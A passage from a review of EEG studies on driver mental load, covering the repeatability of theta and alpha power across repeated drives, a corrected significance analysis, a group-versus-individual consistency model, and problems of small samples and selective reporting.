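Even without artefacts, a car can use a marker only if the marker responds similarly each time the same person drives. Getzmann and colleagues tested this with 127 participants, the largest sample of any EEG study discussed here. The participants drove the same 30 km route twice, about 13 months apart, wearing ten electrodes around each ear.

As a group, the drivers had a higher share of theta and a lower share of alpha on demanding sections, and neither pattern changed significantly between the two visits. The team also used the two bands to classify each ten-metre stretch of road as low, medium or high in mental load. The classification was the same on both visits for 72% of the stretches, and no stretch switched between low and high.

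Individual drivers were much less consistent. For each person, the researchers correlated relative power along the route on the first visit with relative power on the second. The correlation exceeded 0.3 in only 7 of the 127 people for alpha and 14 for theta. A correlation of 0.3 means that one drive accounts for 9% of the variation in the other.

The paper reports significant positive correlations in 73% of people for alpha and 80% for theta, but these percentages are too high. With 3,000 independent stretches of road, a correlation of 0.04 would be significant, but the stretches were not independent because the team smoothed the data over about nine at a time. If smoothing left about 333 independent values (3,000 / 9), the threshold would be about 0.11. Only about two in five people had a correlation above 0.1 for alpha, and about three in five for theta.

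A group can be this consistent when its members are not because averaging removes whatever is specific to one person on one day. Suppose that the road accounts for a share s of the variation in each person's signal, in the same way for everyone, and that the rest is random. The correlation between the group averages from two visits by N people is then

r = s / (s + (1 − s)/N).

The group's estimated load along the route had a correlation of 0.729 between the two visits. With N = 127, the formula gives s ≈ 0.02, so the road would need to account for only 2% of the variation in each driver's signal to produce that correlation. The model is too simple, since each driver probably also has a consistent response of their own, but it shows why we can infer little about one driver from a clear group curve.

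The low individual correlations are partly due to the short stretches of road. At 100 km/h a car covers 90 metres in about three seconds, and traffic will not have been identical on both drives. Harvy and colleagues found that averages over many minutes were more repeatable for theta, and Lohani and colleagues found the same for alpha. But a monitor that averaged for that long would be slow to detect a change in attention.

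A driver's baseline can also shift between drives. In Getzmann and colleagues' study, absolute alpha was higher on the second visit, when drivers completed the route about five minutes faster. They may have been more relaxed on a familiar road. A monitor calibrated on someone's first drive could misclassify that change as inattention.

### Small samples and unreported measures

Chance could explain some of the conflicts, but not all. In Oldenburg, the average difference in alpha between the two drives was about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the differences for individual drivers. An experiment with 20 people would almost never miss an effect that large, so chance cannot explain why the NASA team found no effect in three attempts. Their drivers must have responded differently, or their method must have hidden the change.

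The theta difference in the Oldenburg study was only 0.54 standard deviations. An experiment with 20 people would detect a difference that size about 60% of the time, and less often after averaging over four electrodes. The Oldenburg and NASA theta results could therefore both be accurate reports of the same small effect.

The dashes in the table also matter because a team that records several bands at several electrodes can make many comparisons, and readers usually see only some of them. Affanni and colleagues calculated power in five bands but give test results only for beta, which they had chosen as their measure of stress. Aminosharieh Najafi and colleagues presented a group that is almost certainly the same ten people, and showed only beta from O2, the electrode with the strongest result in the earlier paper. Neither choice is improper, but readers can't check whether alpha and theta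 also changed. The test-track and Utah papers do not report beta.

A meta-analysis can help with small samples, but band-power results are difficult to combine. A change in relative power cannot be converted into decibels without knowing total power, and several of the papers share participants, so counting each paper separately would give some drivers too much weight. The null result for workload in Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis is also ambiguous. It could mean that supervising a car takes about as much effort as driving it, or that supervising is harder in some conditions and easier in others, with differences that cancel out in the average.

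It would be more useful to reanalyse the band-power studies' original recordings with the same electrodes, cleaning method and band limits, and to separate the background from the rhythms. But Scanlon and colleagues cannot share their raw data because their ethics approval did not cover it. For new experiments, researchers could agree to publish a minimum set of results, whether or not the differences are significant, including absolute power in all three bands at Fz and Pz for each driving mode.
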